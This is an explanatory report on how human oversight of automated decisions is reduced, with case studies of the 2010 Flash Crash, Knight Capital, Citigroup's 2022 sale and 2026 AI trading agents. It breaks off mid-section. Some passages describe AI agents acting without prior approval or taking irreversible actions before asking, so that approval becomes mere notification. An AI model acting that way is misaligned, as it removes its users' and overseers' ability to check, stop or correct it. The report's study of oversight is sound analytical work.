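# How human oversight is reduced in trading, medicine and military targeting, and whether it happens step by step

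## What human oversight consists of, and how to tell that it has been reduced

Human oversight of an automated system is any arrangement by which people can check, correct or stop what the system does. It matters most where the system's output takes effect directly, as when an order reaches a stock exchange, a patient goes home without seeing a doctor, or a missile leaves its launcher. In finance, medicine and defence, people once made or approved nearly all such decisions. Software now makes many of them with less human review, with results that range from good to fatal. A common account holds that oversight shrinks gradually, through steps that each look reasonable at the time. Testing that account requires a definition of oversight precise enough for two observers to agree that it has shrunk, and a way to tell a gradual loss from a sudden one.

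### Four kinds of oversight

Under prior approval, a person must agree to each decision before it takes effect, as when a child's phone sends every app purchase to a parent for approval. Under supervision with veto, the system acts unless a watching person stops it, as cruise control holds a car's speed until the driver brakes. In after-the-fact review, a person checks some or all decisions after they take effect, as a cardholder does when reading the monthly statement and disputing a charge. With a preset limit, someone sets a bound in advance and the system enforces it automatically, as with a daily maximum on cash withdrawals.

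Engineers and lawyers often call prior approval "human in the loop" and supervision with a veto "human on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the difference in causal terms: a process that requires approval produces no decision without the person's contribution, whereas a process subject to a veto runs by default and the person can only redirect it. If the reviewer is absent or asleep, only the second process goes ahead.

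After-the-fact review and preset limits also leave the system running by default, and neither gives anyone a say in an individual decision as it happens. Review changes later decisions, and a limit narrows the decisions the system can make. The cardholder may get the money back, but that is a remedy after the decision. Baum and Laux add two refinements for cases that are hard to classify. If a firm holds a day's decisions overnight and releases them only after someone has looked through the batch, the review still comes before the decisions take effect, however long the delay. A limit that nobody can revisit once the system is in use is part of the system's design, because a limit counts as oversight only while people can inspect the results and change the limit.

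One machine can combine several of these arrangements. In an example from the same paper, a self-driving car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks a route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person may still adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. Whether the car has human oversight therefore depends on which class of decisions is being considered.

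### The scale of levels of automation

The best-known attempt to grade such arrangements came from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how a person on the surface and a computer could share control of a remote vehicle and its manipulator arms. Sheridan called this supervisory control. In his definition, quoted in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), operators programme a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself runs the control loop.

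Most later writers use the ten-level form of the scale given in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and then reports to the person, either always (level 7), on request (level 8) or only when its own program calls for it (level 9). At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

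Parasuraman and his co-authors also split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A hospital might let software acquire and analyse every image while a doctor still decides and acts, which puts the first two functions high on the scale and the other two low. The split helps in tracing reductions in oversight because an organisation can leave the decision at level 5 for years while it automates more and more of the analysis. The approval step stays the same, but the person who approves knows less, and eventually sees only what the software has selected and ranked.

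The scale has weaknesses as a measure of oversight. Baum and Laux object that it treats the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment, when that is the point at which the machine no longer needs a person's approval and acts unless someone stops it. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agreed in a reply to a colleague that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems. A level also describes only what the machine permits, so two clinics can both be at level 5 even if doctors in one spend ten minutes on a case and doctors in the other spend ten seconds.

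### Five measures

A fuller description needs five measures:

- the share of decisions that people review
- the timing of the review, which may come before, during or after the decision takes effect
- the time that a reviewer spends on each decision
- the independence of the reviewer's judgement from the system's output
- the reviewer's power to stop the action

Oversight has been reduced when any of these falls, or when review happens later, without a matching gain elsewhere. A reduction is not necessarily bad, since some reviews use a lot of resources and catch almost nothing.

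By these measures, the statement that "a human is in the loop" conveys little, partly because people use the phrase for quite different set-ups. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three traditions: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the consequential act; and machine learning, where the person supplies feedback for training. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use tools from the theory of computation to classify the set-ups. In the weakest, the program reaches its answer by itself and the person only monitors it. In another, the program does its work and then puts one question to a person, whose reply settles the outcome. In the most involved, the program can consult the person repeatedly and use each reply in what it does next. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*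 argues that safety and legal status vary greatly between these set-ups.

The phrase fixes two of the five measures if it is read strictly, because a person must then act on every decision before it takes effect. If it means only that somebody could step in, it fixes just the timing. The phrase can remain true even when the time spent, the person's independence and their real power to stop a decision have all fallen to almost nothing.

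Public administration has examples of each. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, collected several in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records against welfare claims, staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices. Many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Here the time per decision fell sharply. Time is a crude measure, because some tasks are quicker than others. As the EDPS points out, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence, so it is more useful to compare the time per decision with how long reviewers once took on the same task.

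Independence is harder to observe. In 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the rating. Agreement alone proves little, because a careful officer would also agree with an accurate tool most of the time. Officers' responses to the tool's mistakes distinguish careful agreement from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Baum and Laux propose a related test, which is whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgement by other means. A judge who receives a risk score still has the case file, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a computer-generated overlay has nothing to check the overlay against.

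People with formal authority to stop or override a system may not be able to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. The obstacle can also be technical. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, does something irreversible before asking for approval, its request only notifies the person of what has already happened. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 documented incidents with deployed agents, found that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how someone has configured the system as well as on the model. It also found failures that an approval checkpoint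 would have missed.

A review is nominal when the rules require it and the records show it, but it is too brief or too dependent on the system to catch errors. The five measures detect nominal review reasonably well, but none directly captures whether the reviewer wants to prevent harm. The EDPS, following earlier academic work, calls this "fitting intentions" and lists it as one of four conditions for effective oversight. The other three are a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, and the freedom to override. Intentions tend to show up indirectly, in how long reviewers look and how often they refuse.

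### A worked example with 1,000 decisions

The following invented figures illustrate how the measures trade off. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each decision notices 80% of the errors, while one who spends 30 seconds notices 30%.

| Arrangement | Reviewer hours | Errors stopped before they take effect | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
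| Review all beforehand, 5 minutes each | 83 | 16 | Original rule |
| Review a 10% sample afterwards, 5 minutes each | 8.3 | 0 | Changed |
| Review all beforehand, 30 seconds each | 8.3 | 6 | Original rule |

Sampling and hurrying save the same 75 hours. Sampling can't prevent errors, because every decision has already taken effect before it is reviewed, though an organisation may be able to reverse some of the errors it finds. It also requires someone to rewrite the rule, which leaves a dated document and usually a person who can explain the choice. Reviewers can hurry without a rule change or any such record. An auditor who checked only that each decision carried an approval would find full compliance whether reviewers spent five minutes or 30 seconds on each one.

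Hurrying still looks better on these numbers, since it stops six errors for the same labour, but it gives a worse estimate of the system's error rate. The sample contains two errors on average and the reviewer finds 1.6 of them, which suggests an error rate of 1.6%, fairly close to the true 2% (though a sample this small would be noisy). The hurried reviewers find six errors in 1,000 decisions, which suggests a rate of 0.6%, less than a third of the true one. A manager could cite that figure in good faith as grounds for reviewing even less.

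The time needed to stop each error also explains why a cut in review time can look sensible. Going from 30 seconds to five minutes stops ten more errors and takes 75 more hours, or seven and a half hours per error. That is far too long to spend preventing a misfiled invoice, but well worth it to prevent a missed cancer.

### Staged reduction, drift and one-step change

Oversight can shrink in three ways. In a staged reduction, an organisation withdraws review in planned steps, each tied to a number of cases or a result. In drift, review weakens in practice while the written rule stays the same. In a one-step change, whoever controls the rule removes the requirement for prior approval for a class of decisions all at once.

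A staged reduction in oversight should leave a plan, written before the first step, that sets thresholds, and some sign that people reviewed the results at each threshold and could have stopped there. A plan written afterwards to describe steps already taken does not count. A one-step reduction leaves a dated order, law or software setting, and the share of decisions that people approve beforehand drops from all to none on that date.

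No document records a gradual decline in oversight, so it has to be detected from logs of how long reviewers spend on each decision, how often they reject the system's recommendations, and above all what share of deliberately planted errors they catch. A falling rejection rate may mean that reviewers have stopped checking or that the system has improved, and only an independent count of errors can show which.

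The paths can also combine. Suppose the reviewers in the example gradually cut their review time from five minutes to 30 seconds over two years, and their employer then abolishes the review. The abolition is a sudden change, but it leads to six more missed errors, after the shorter reviews had already led to ten. A historian who dated the loss from the change of rule would overlook that most of it happened earlier.

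Whether a reduction in oversight looks gradual also depends on whether one counts the decisions of one user or of many. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's usage study, as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes the shift towards autonomy as gradual and suggests that trust built up steadily, but says some users may simply be setting the product to suit themselves. According to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the longest uninterrupted runs went from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, without sharp breaks when new models came out. Yet each user who turns on automatic approval makes the change in one step, and many users doing so on different days add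 up to a smooth curve.

### The claim and its rivals

This report tests the claim that people lose oversight through small steps, each of which looks reasonable. Some versions use this claim as the first half of a larger argument that such steps add up to a loss of control. A case supports the claim if it contains several separate reductions, if someone had a respectable reason for each, and if the total exceeds what anyone agreed to at the start. The last condition excludes staged reductions that were planned in advance, which show that oversight can be reduced gradually but do not support the idea that this happens unnoticed.

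One competing view is that oversight is reduced in jumps. On this view, the typical reduction is a single decision, made by an identifiable person on a particular date, because a new kind of system has arrived or because events leave no time for review. Monitoring trends in reviewers' behaviour makes sense if losses are gradual, but if they come in jumps, the focus should be on the few meetings at which somebody can change the rule.

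The other rival view is that oversight changes form without shrinking, as people stop approving individual decisions and instead set limits and step in when something looks wrong. The Claude Code figures give this view some support. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Baum and Laux offer an argument for it, that a prepared supervisor with a working veto can protect people better than a clerk who must click "approve" on everything. Mitchell and colleagues, however, argue that extended use of automation erodes the skills a supervisor needs, so the person given the new role may be unable to do it.

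Oversight has changed form rather than been reduced only if people can still stop or undo about as many harmful errors as before. More interruptions do not show this, because they may mean only that more is going wrong. Preset limits make it hard to judge whether people can still do so, since a limit catches only the errors that its author thought to express as a number. A cap on order size will block an order for a million shares that should have been for a thousand, but it will let through an order of ordinary size for the wrong company.

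## Stock trading: from approving each order to setting limits in advance

In the early 1970s, several people handled each order on the New York Stock Exchange. A customer telephoned a broker, a clerk relayed the order to the trading floor, and a floor broker carried it to a specialist, the dealer the exchange had assigned to that stock. The specialist kept the list of waiting orders, matched buyers with sellers, and had a duty to trade with the firm's own money when nobody else would. Although none of these people was there mainly to catch mistakes, each read the order before it took effect and could question one that looked wrong. Handling orders manually therefore also provided a kind of prior approval.

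That handling disappeared over about thirty years, in steps that nobody had planned as a series. In 1976 the exchange began sending small orders electronically to the specialist's post, which cut out the floor broker but left the specialist to complete the trade. In the 1980s large investors took up program trading, in which a computer sends orders for a whole basket of stocks at once, so one human decision could cover hundreds of orders. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, and a presidential task force put part of the blame on programs that sold automatically as prices fell. The exchanges responded with circuit breakers, preset limits that apply to the whole market rather than to individual orders and halt all trading after a fall of a set size.

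The specialists lost their central role after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, adopted new rules in 2005. The rules let traders bypass any quoted price they could not reach automatically, including any that depended on a person's response. The New York exchange moved most of its trading to electronic matching over the next two years. According to the SEC's 2010 review of market structure, the exchange took 10.1 seconds on average to complete a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% to 25% over the same period, as orders went to faster electronic rivals. Because exchanges competed on speed, any exchange that kept people in the process risked losing orders.

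High-frequency trading developed in these electronic markets. Firms' computers buy and sell thousands of times a day and often hold a position for only seconds. Figures for the automated share of trading measure different things. Program trading made up about a tenth of New York Stock Exchange volume at the end of the 1980s and about half by the mid-2000s. The SEC's 2010 review cited estimates that high-frequency firms accounted for half of all US share trading or more, and research firms' later estimates have mostly stayed near half. The share for all algorithms must be higher, since pension and mutual funds also use them to split up large orders. An exact current figure is hard to give because the public record of trades does not show which ones a computer initiated.

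### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's central description of the crash and add their own analysis of trading records.

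In the staff's account, an unnamed mutual fund company decided to protect its shareholdings against a fall by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company used an algorithm whose only instruction was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

Volume is a poor guide to how much to sell when computers are trading with each other. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency firms then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 80,000, it sells 7,200, even though no new buyer has appeared. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The same company had made another sale of at least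 this size in the previous twelve months, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that also took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The sell algorithm starts |
| 2:42 | The Dow is down 3.9% on the previous day's close |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 E-minis but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
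| 2:45:28 | The E-mini has fallen 5.1% since 2:32, and under 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain; the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:47 | The Dow is down 9.16% |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its price before the fall |

A five-second pause stopped the fall in futures. The exchange's software triggered it, without a decision by any official, when the next trades threatened to set off a cascade of further sales. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). This gave buyers' orders time to build up. The older market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the Dow had not fallen far enough, as the SEC's chair Schapiro (2010) told the Senate.

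Individual stocks kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Procter & Gamble was down about 37% at its lowest, according to the SEC. The New York exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a stock whose price moved too fast, which took effect for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, noted that orders were then re-routed to other venues where there may have been fewer buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% higher or lower than at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, so in this case review after the fact undid the harm.

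People intervened during the 2010 crash, with mixed results. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation before resuming. Some staff then withdrew from the market, which removed buyers when they were most needed. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen so much that they could follow only some of their usual stocks, which meant manual trading was no longer an adequate fallback.

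The causes remain in dispute. The staff narrative starts from the mutual fund's sale. Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of CME Group, had told the Senate in May that his exchange found no trading that appeared erroneous or that caused the break in share prices. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders bought or sold the last few contracts at the best price before slower traders could, which moved the price against the slower traders, including the traditional market makers who might have absorbed the sale. In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but it is unclear how much his orders affected the market that afternoon.

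Whichever account is right, reviewing the seller's orders one at a time probably would not have helped much, because each was small and matched what the company had asked for. A person had approved the sale as a whole, and the missing safeguard was a price limit on that approval. The high-frequency firms' contribution was harder for any reviewer to catch because it arose from the interaction of many firms' programs.

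### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The loss at Knight Capital, a New Jersey firm that handled orders for retail brokers, came from the firm's own software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* traces it to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Knight's routing system took a customer's order, called the parent, and split it into smaller child orders for the market. The old code kept sending child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the system and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 Knight wrote a new feature and reused the software switch that had once activated the old code. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

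When the market opened on 1 August, the switch activated the old code on the eighth server, which sent child orders without stopping. The system turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Staff trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those as well. Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt.

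The SEC found that before the market opened, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that named the router and identified an error. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them on arrival, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight also had a preset $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. In practice it worked only as a weak form of supervision, because stopping the losses depended on a person noticing a figure on a screen.

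### What replaced order-by-order review

Regulators required limits at several points along an order's path instead of trying to restore human approval of each order. The mistaken order for a million shares instead of a thousand illustrates what each limit does. If the shares trade at $50, the client has asked for $50 million of stock instead of $50,000.

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies before the order reaches an exchange. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, partly to stop brokers from letting clients trade through their connections without any checks. The broker must run automatic controls that reject orders over a set size or price and stop clients from exceeding their credit. The broker chooses the maximum order size. If it is $5 million, the broker's system rejects the mistaken order and nobody outside learns of it, but if it is $100 million, the same order passes.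 Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule* notes that Knight's case was the first the SEC brought under the rule, so the rule was already in force when the firm failed.

Price bands take effect at the exchange. Within two weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on a rule to pause trading in any stock that moved too far. The lasting version, which exchanges introduced from 2013, forbids trades more than a set percentage from the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the figure is normally 5%, so the mistaken order can buy at no more than $52.50. If the price stays at the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes on every US exchange, so orders can't escape to another exchange as those for Procter & Gamble did. The bands limit the damage from a sudden error better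 than from a slow one, because they move with the average. An algorithm that spreads the million shares over a day could push the price well past $52.50 without touching a band.

European Union rules in force since January 2018 place more responsibility on the firm that runs the algorithm. The firm must test the algorithm before use, monitor it in real time, and have a kill switch that immediately cancels all the firm's unfilled orders. It must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat the same action before the system shuts it down until a designated person restarts it. If the client's software resent the million-share order every second, this limit would stop it after a fixed number of attempts. The kill switch would cancel any unfilled orders, but the client would still own the shares already bought. Knight's old code would have hit a repetition limit early. Britain kept similar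 requirements after it left the EU.

A normal-sized order for the wrong company would still pass all of these controls. This matters for private investors' AI agents because they may choose the company as well as place the order.

### Citigroup's mistaken sale, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had all these kinds of control when one of its traders tried to sell $58 million of European shares on a UK bank holiday. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reports that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

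The trader did check the size, but the figure displayed was wrong. It should have been the number of units multiplied by the index price of $7,684.40. Because a data feed had failed, the software multiplied the units by minus one instead and displayed minus 58 million, which looked like the intended amount. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. On the five measures, the review took place before the trade but was not independent of the faulty system.

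A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 visible at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them concerned hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft warnings. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings by clicking a single button, "Override soft warnings", which could be done without needing to scroll. One soft warning, at the bottom of the list, should have given the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the system could not find the figure.

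| Control | Kind of oversight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of $2bn or 200 million shares per order | Preset limit | Blocked 58 orders worth $248bn |
| Pop-up with 711 warnings | Prior approval | Trader overrode all the soft warnings |
| Final confirmation showing about $196bn | Prior approval | Trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Automatic check | Stopped 7 orders worth $7bn |
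| Four controls in the trading algorithm's system | Preset limits | Suspended 242 orders worth $163bn |
| Desk receiving 284 alerts about large orders | Supervision | Staff did not escalate them |
| Separate team watching for disorderly trading | Supervision | Sent an email 20 minutes after the cancellation |
| Trader's own look at the desk's risk figures | Supervision with veto | Trader cancelled the rest |

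Automatic controls blocked or suspended orders worth $418 billion, or 94% of the basket. The two steps that required a person's agreement did not stop any of the orders. The algorithm was selling gradually over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. Even so, the sale coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad index of European shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

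The monitoring failed for ordinary reasons. The team that normally watched these orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk six minutes before the mistake. When the market fell, staff on that desk phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why, while alerts about their own firm's orders were waiting in their monitoring system. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have displayed. The trader noticed the mistake while looking at the risk figures to check a junior colleague's work.

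Several limits were missing or too loose. A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole basket, but the London desk had no such block, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013. Another control suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. On another Citigroup system, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required, because they did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but nobody independent checked any of them.

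Habit had also weakened the warnings. After a smaller error in November 2020, a trader on the same desk explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with data and price limits. That year, internal auditors found that managers did not monitor how traders overrode soft warnings. Traders still had to confirm, but the confirmation had become a much weaker check, which is a case of drift.

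Within eleven days of the accident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, cut the maximum for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5%. The two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million. The new basket limit is still almost 70 times the sale the trader meant to make, so catching errors below that limit would still depend heavily on the warnings.

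### Whether oversight shrank or moved

The best argument that oversight moved rather than shrank starts with the fact that a preset limit checks every order before it takes effect, and is as strict with the last order of the day as with the first. At Citigroup, the limits did nearly all of the blocking, even though some were badly set, and the human approvals blocked nothing. A working limit would also have saved Knight, where the people involved received warnings but did not read them. People still choose the limits, can tighten them within days, and can cancel trades afterwards. It is also unclear how well oversight worked on the old trading floor. There is no record of how many mistakes clerks and specialists caught, and human specialists did not prevent the crash of 1987.

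On the other reading, people gave up judging individual orders in exchange for narrower controls. A clerk could have asked whether a customer really wanted that company, or why a fund was selling so fast in a falling market, but a size limit checks for neither problem. People also have to maintain the limits, and Citigroup's staff neglected this for years even as its auditors and regulator raised concerns about its controls. When the limits fail, a person must notice and act while a machine is trading, which took 14 minutes at Citigroup and 45 at Knight. Some people who tried to trade by hand in the Flash Crash could not keep up.

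For gross errors of size and price, the first reading seems stronger, and today's markets may well stop more of them than the trading floor did. For errors that nobody has defined numerically, oversight has shrunk. The history partly supports the claim that people lose oversight in small steps, since each step had a respectable reason and no plan covered them all. But the largest change, the move to electronic matching after 2005, followed a rule that the SEC adopted after a long public argument. The less visible losses of oversight came later, inside firms, when someone raised a limit for a good reason and nobody reviewed it afterwards.

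## Private investors' AI agents: trading without asking first

Private investors who trade through an app have usually approved each order themselves. Robinhood, a US brokerage that mainly serves private investors, had an AI assistant that could fill in an order form. Robinhood's *Cortex Agreement* required the customer to review the price, quantity and fees and then tap a confirmation button. Standing instructions, such as buying an index fund every month, removed the need to confirm each order, but the customer had still chosen the fund.

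In 2026 several platforms began letting customers delegate the choice as well, to AI agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), from the commercial comparison site Finder, gives the launch dates as 31 March for the brokerage app Public, 27 May for Robinhood, 11 June for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and late June for the finance app SoFi. The brokerage Moomoo launched its version in April, and Webull, another brokerage, also launched one that year. Robinhood and Webull let customers connect an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT, while Finder describes Public and SoFi as keeping the AI inside their own apps.

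### Connecting an agent at Robinhood

The customer first connects an AI product of their choice to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI programs operate other services. The customer then logs in on a desktop computer, opens a separate "agentic" account and puts money into it. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can trade only in that account but can read all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past orders. This information passes to the AI company and falls under that company's terms.

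Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the agent's tools. One finds a company's ticker symbol from all or part of its name. Others place orders, cancel them, or simulate them and return any warnings. Those warnings go to the agent, so a customer who isn't watching may never see them, whereas Citigroup's trader had the pop-up on his screen.

The agent can place an order without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls 2% or more in a day. The customer approves this instruction once. If the stock has ten such days, the agent spends $1,000 without anyone having to consider whether the company is still worth owning. Apart from the broker's automatic checks on orders, the only firm limit is the money in the account.

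The customer gets a push notification after each trade and can view a live feed of the agent's activity. One tap disconnects the agent, which stops new orders but can't undo a completed trade and may not stop orders already sent. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* states that disabling the agent does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received. That agreement covers employees testing a pre-release agent, not customers. It also allows automated tasks to run as often as every minute, or 390 times in a normal six-and-a-half-hour trading day.

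These arrangements can alert a customer to an order for the wrong company, but they may not prevent it. Suppose a customer asks for $500 of shares in one firm and the agent picks another with a similar name. The order goes through because it is an ordinary size and the account has enough money. The notification arrives after the purchase. The customer can then sell the shares, but has to accept any change in price since the purchase.

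In September Robinhood added agents that run inside its own app. The customer must approve each of these agents' trades by default, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, but can presumably turn this setting off, as the employee testers could. Finder reports that some customers don't yet have the approval setting for outside agents, which is still rolling out. Robinhood therefore released outside agents, which have the weaker check, before its own. It also advertises a coming feature, Agent Loops, that will let an agent research and trade continuously or on a schedule.

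Robinhood's credit card for agents, launched the same day as agent trading, has a stricter rule. Customers who choose not to approve each purchase must set a monthly limit, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*. For the trading account, the limit is the customer's deposit, which can be as large as they like.

### What customers approve on each platform

The comparison below uses Robinhood's own pages and, for the other firms, Finder's review of their published terms. The review did not cover Moomoo.

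| Product | What the customer approves beforehand | Limits on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | The instructions, and each trade if the agent is set to ask | Money in a separate account |
| Robinhood, in-app agent | Each trade, by default | Money in a separate account |
| Public Agents | Each agent, before it starts | The agent acts only within the brokerage's own system |
| SoFi Composer | A set of trading rules, which the customer can test on past prices | The rules themselves |
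| Coinbase for Agents | The limits | Separate account, with caps on capital and trade size and a list of permitted assets |
| Coinbase Advisor | Every action | The approval step |
| Webull | Not specified, but the customer must verify order details | No separate account described |

SoFi's product is the closest to older automation because customers can read the rules before they run. Customers can check much less in advance when they give an agent a general instruction, such as to build a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers, because nobody knows which companies it will pick.

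On the five measures, turning off approval cuts the share of trades a customer reviews beforehand from all to none and moves the review to after the trade. How long customers spend on the trades they still review is unknown. Their review is probably less independent too. Robinhood itself sends the notification, so the customer has a reliable record of what the agent bought, but someone who relied on the agent to research the company may have no other basis for judging whether the purchase was sensible. The customer can still stop the agent, but this only prevents future trades.

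### Who bears the losses

All the terms that Finder reviewed put the risk of a bad trade on the customer. Robinhood (2026) tells customers in the disclosures to its launch announcement that they assume all risk for the agent's orders and that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. The company offers to compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and to help resolve disputes, but it doesn't promise compensation in the announcement.

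The other firms' terms are similar, according to Finder's summary. Public makes the customer solely responsible for checking instructions before activating an agent. Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated decisions. Coinbase Advisor is registered as a fiduciary, with a legal duty to act in the customer's interest, but its terms still make customers fully responsible for their trading. The insurance on US brokerage accounts pays up to $500,000 per customer when a broker fails and assets go missing, but it does not cover a bad trade at a solvent firm.

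It is less certain whether these terms would hold up. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that a disclaimer does not settle whether an autonomous system is legally giving investment advice or, if it is, who the adviser is. The adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers. Market manipulation offences like Navinder Sarao's also depend on what the trader intended, and if an agent places and withdraws orders by its own logic, it is unclear whose intention a prosecutor would have to prove.

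### How much trading agents do

Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information, and some seemed to use them mainly for research. The company later said that about 200,000 customers had such accounts and that their trading totalled over $1.6 billion, Finder reports. On a call with investors on 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that the accounts held more than $250 million and that use was accelerating, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

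These are small fractions of Robinhood's business. Sci-Tech Today's *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) gives 28.7 million funded customers and $396 billion in assets at the end of September. By those figures, about 0.7% of customers had agent accounts, and those accounts held about 0.06% of the assets.

Moomoo expects far more. Its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimated in a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times that agents could execute some 20% of the brokerage's trading volume by the end of 2026. This is a company's forecast about its own product, and Moomoo does not seem to have since published a figure to check it against. Agents' share of volume can be much larger than the share of customers who use them, because a few very active traders account for a lot of volume. The 20% would also include trades that customers had approved, so it would not measure how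 many went ahead without approval.

### Limits, off switches and the Lobstar Wilde transfer

Platforms argue that customers decide how much control to give up and can take it back. Robinhood, which describes its approach as "safety-always", says customers keep control of autonomous trading because they choose the deposit, see every trade and can disconnect at any time. This is a good argument about the total at risk, since at launch agents could only buy shares and sell those they had bought, so a customer could not lose more than the account held. The argument is weaker for individual trades, because Robinhood warns in the same announcement's disclosures that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

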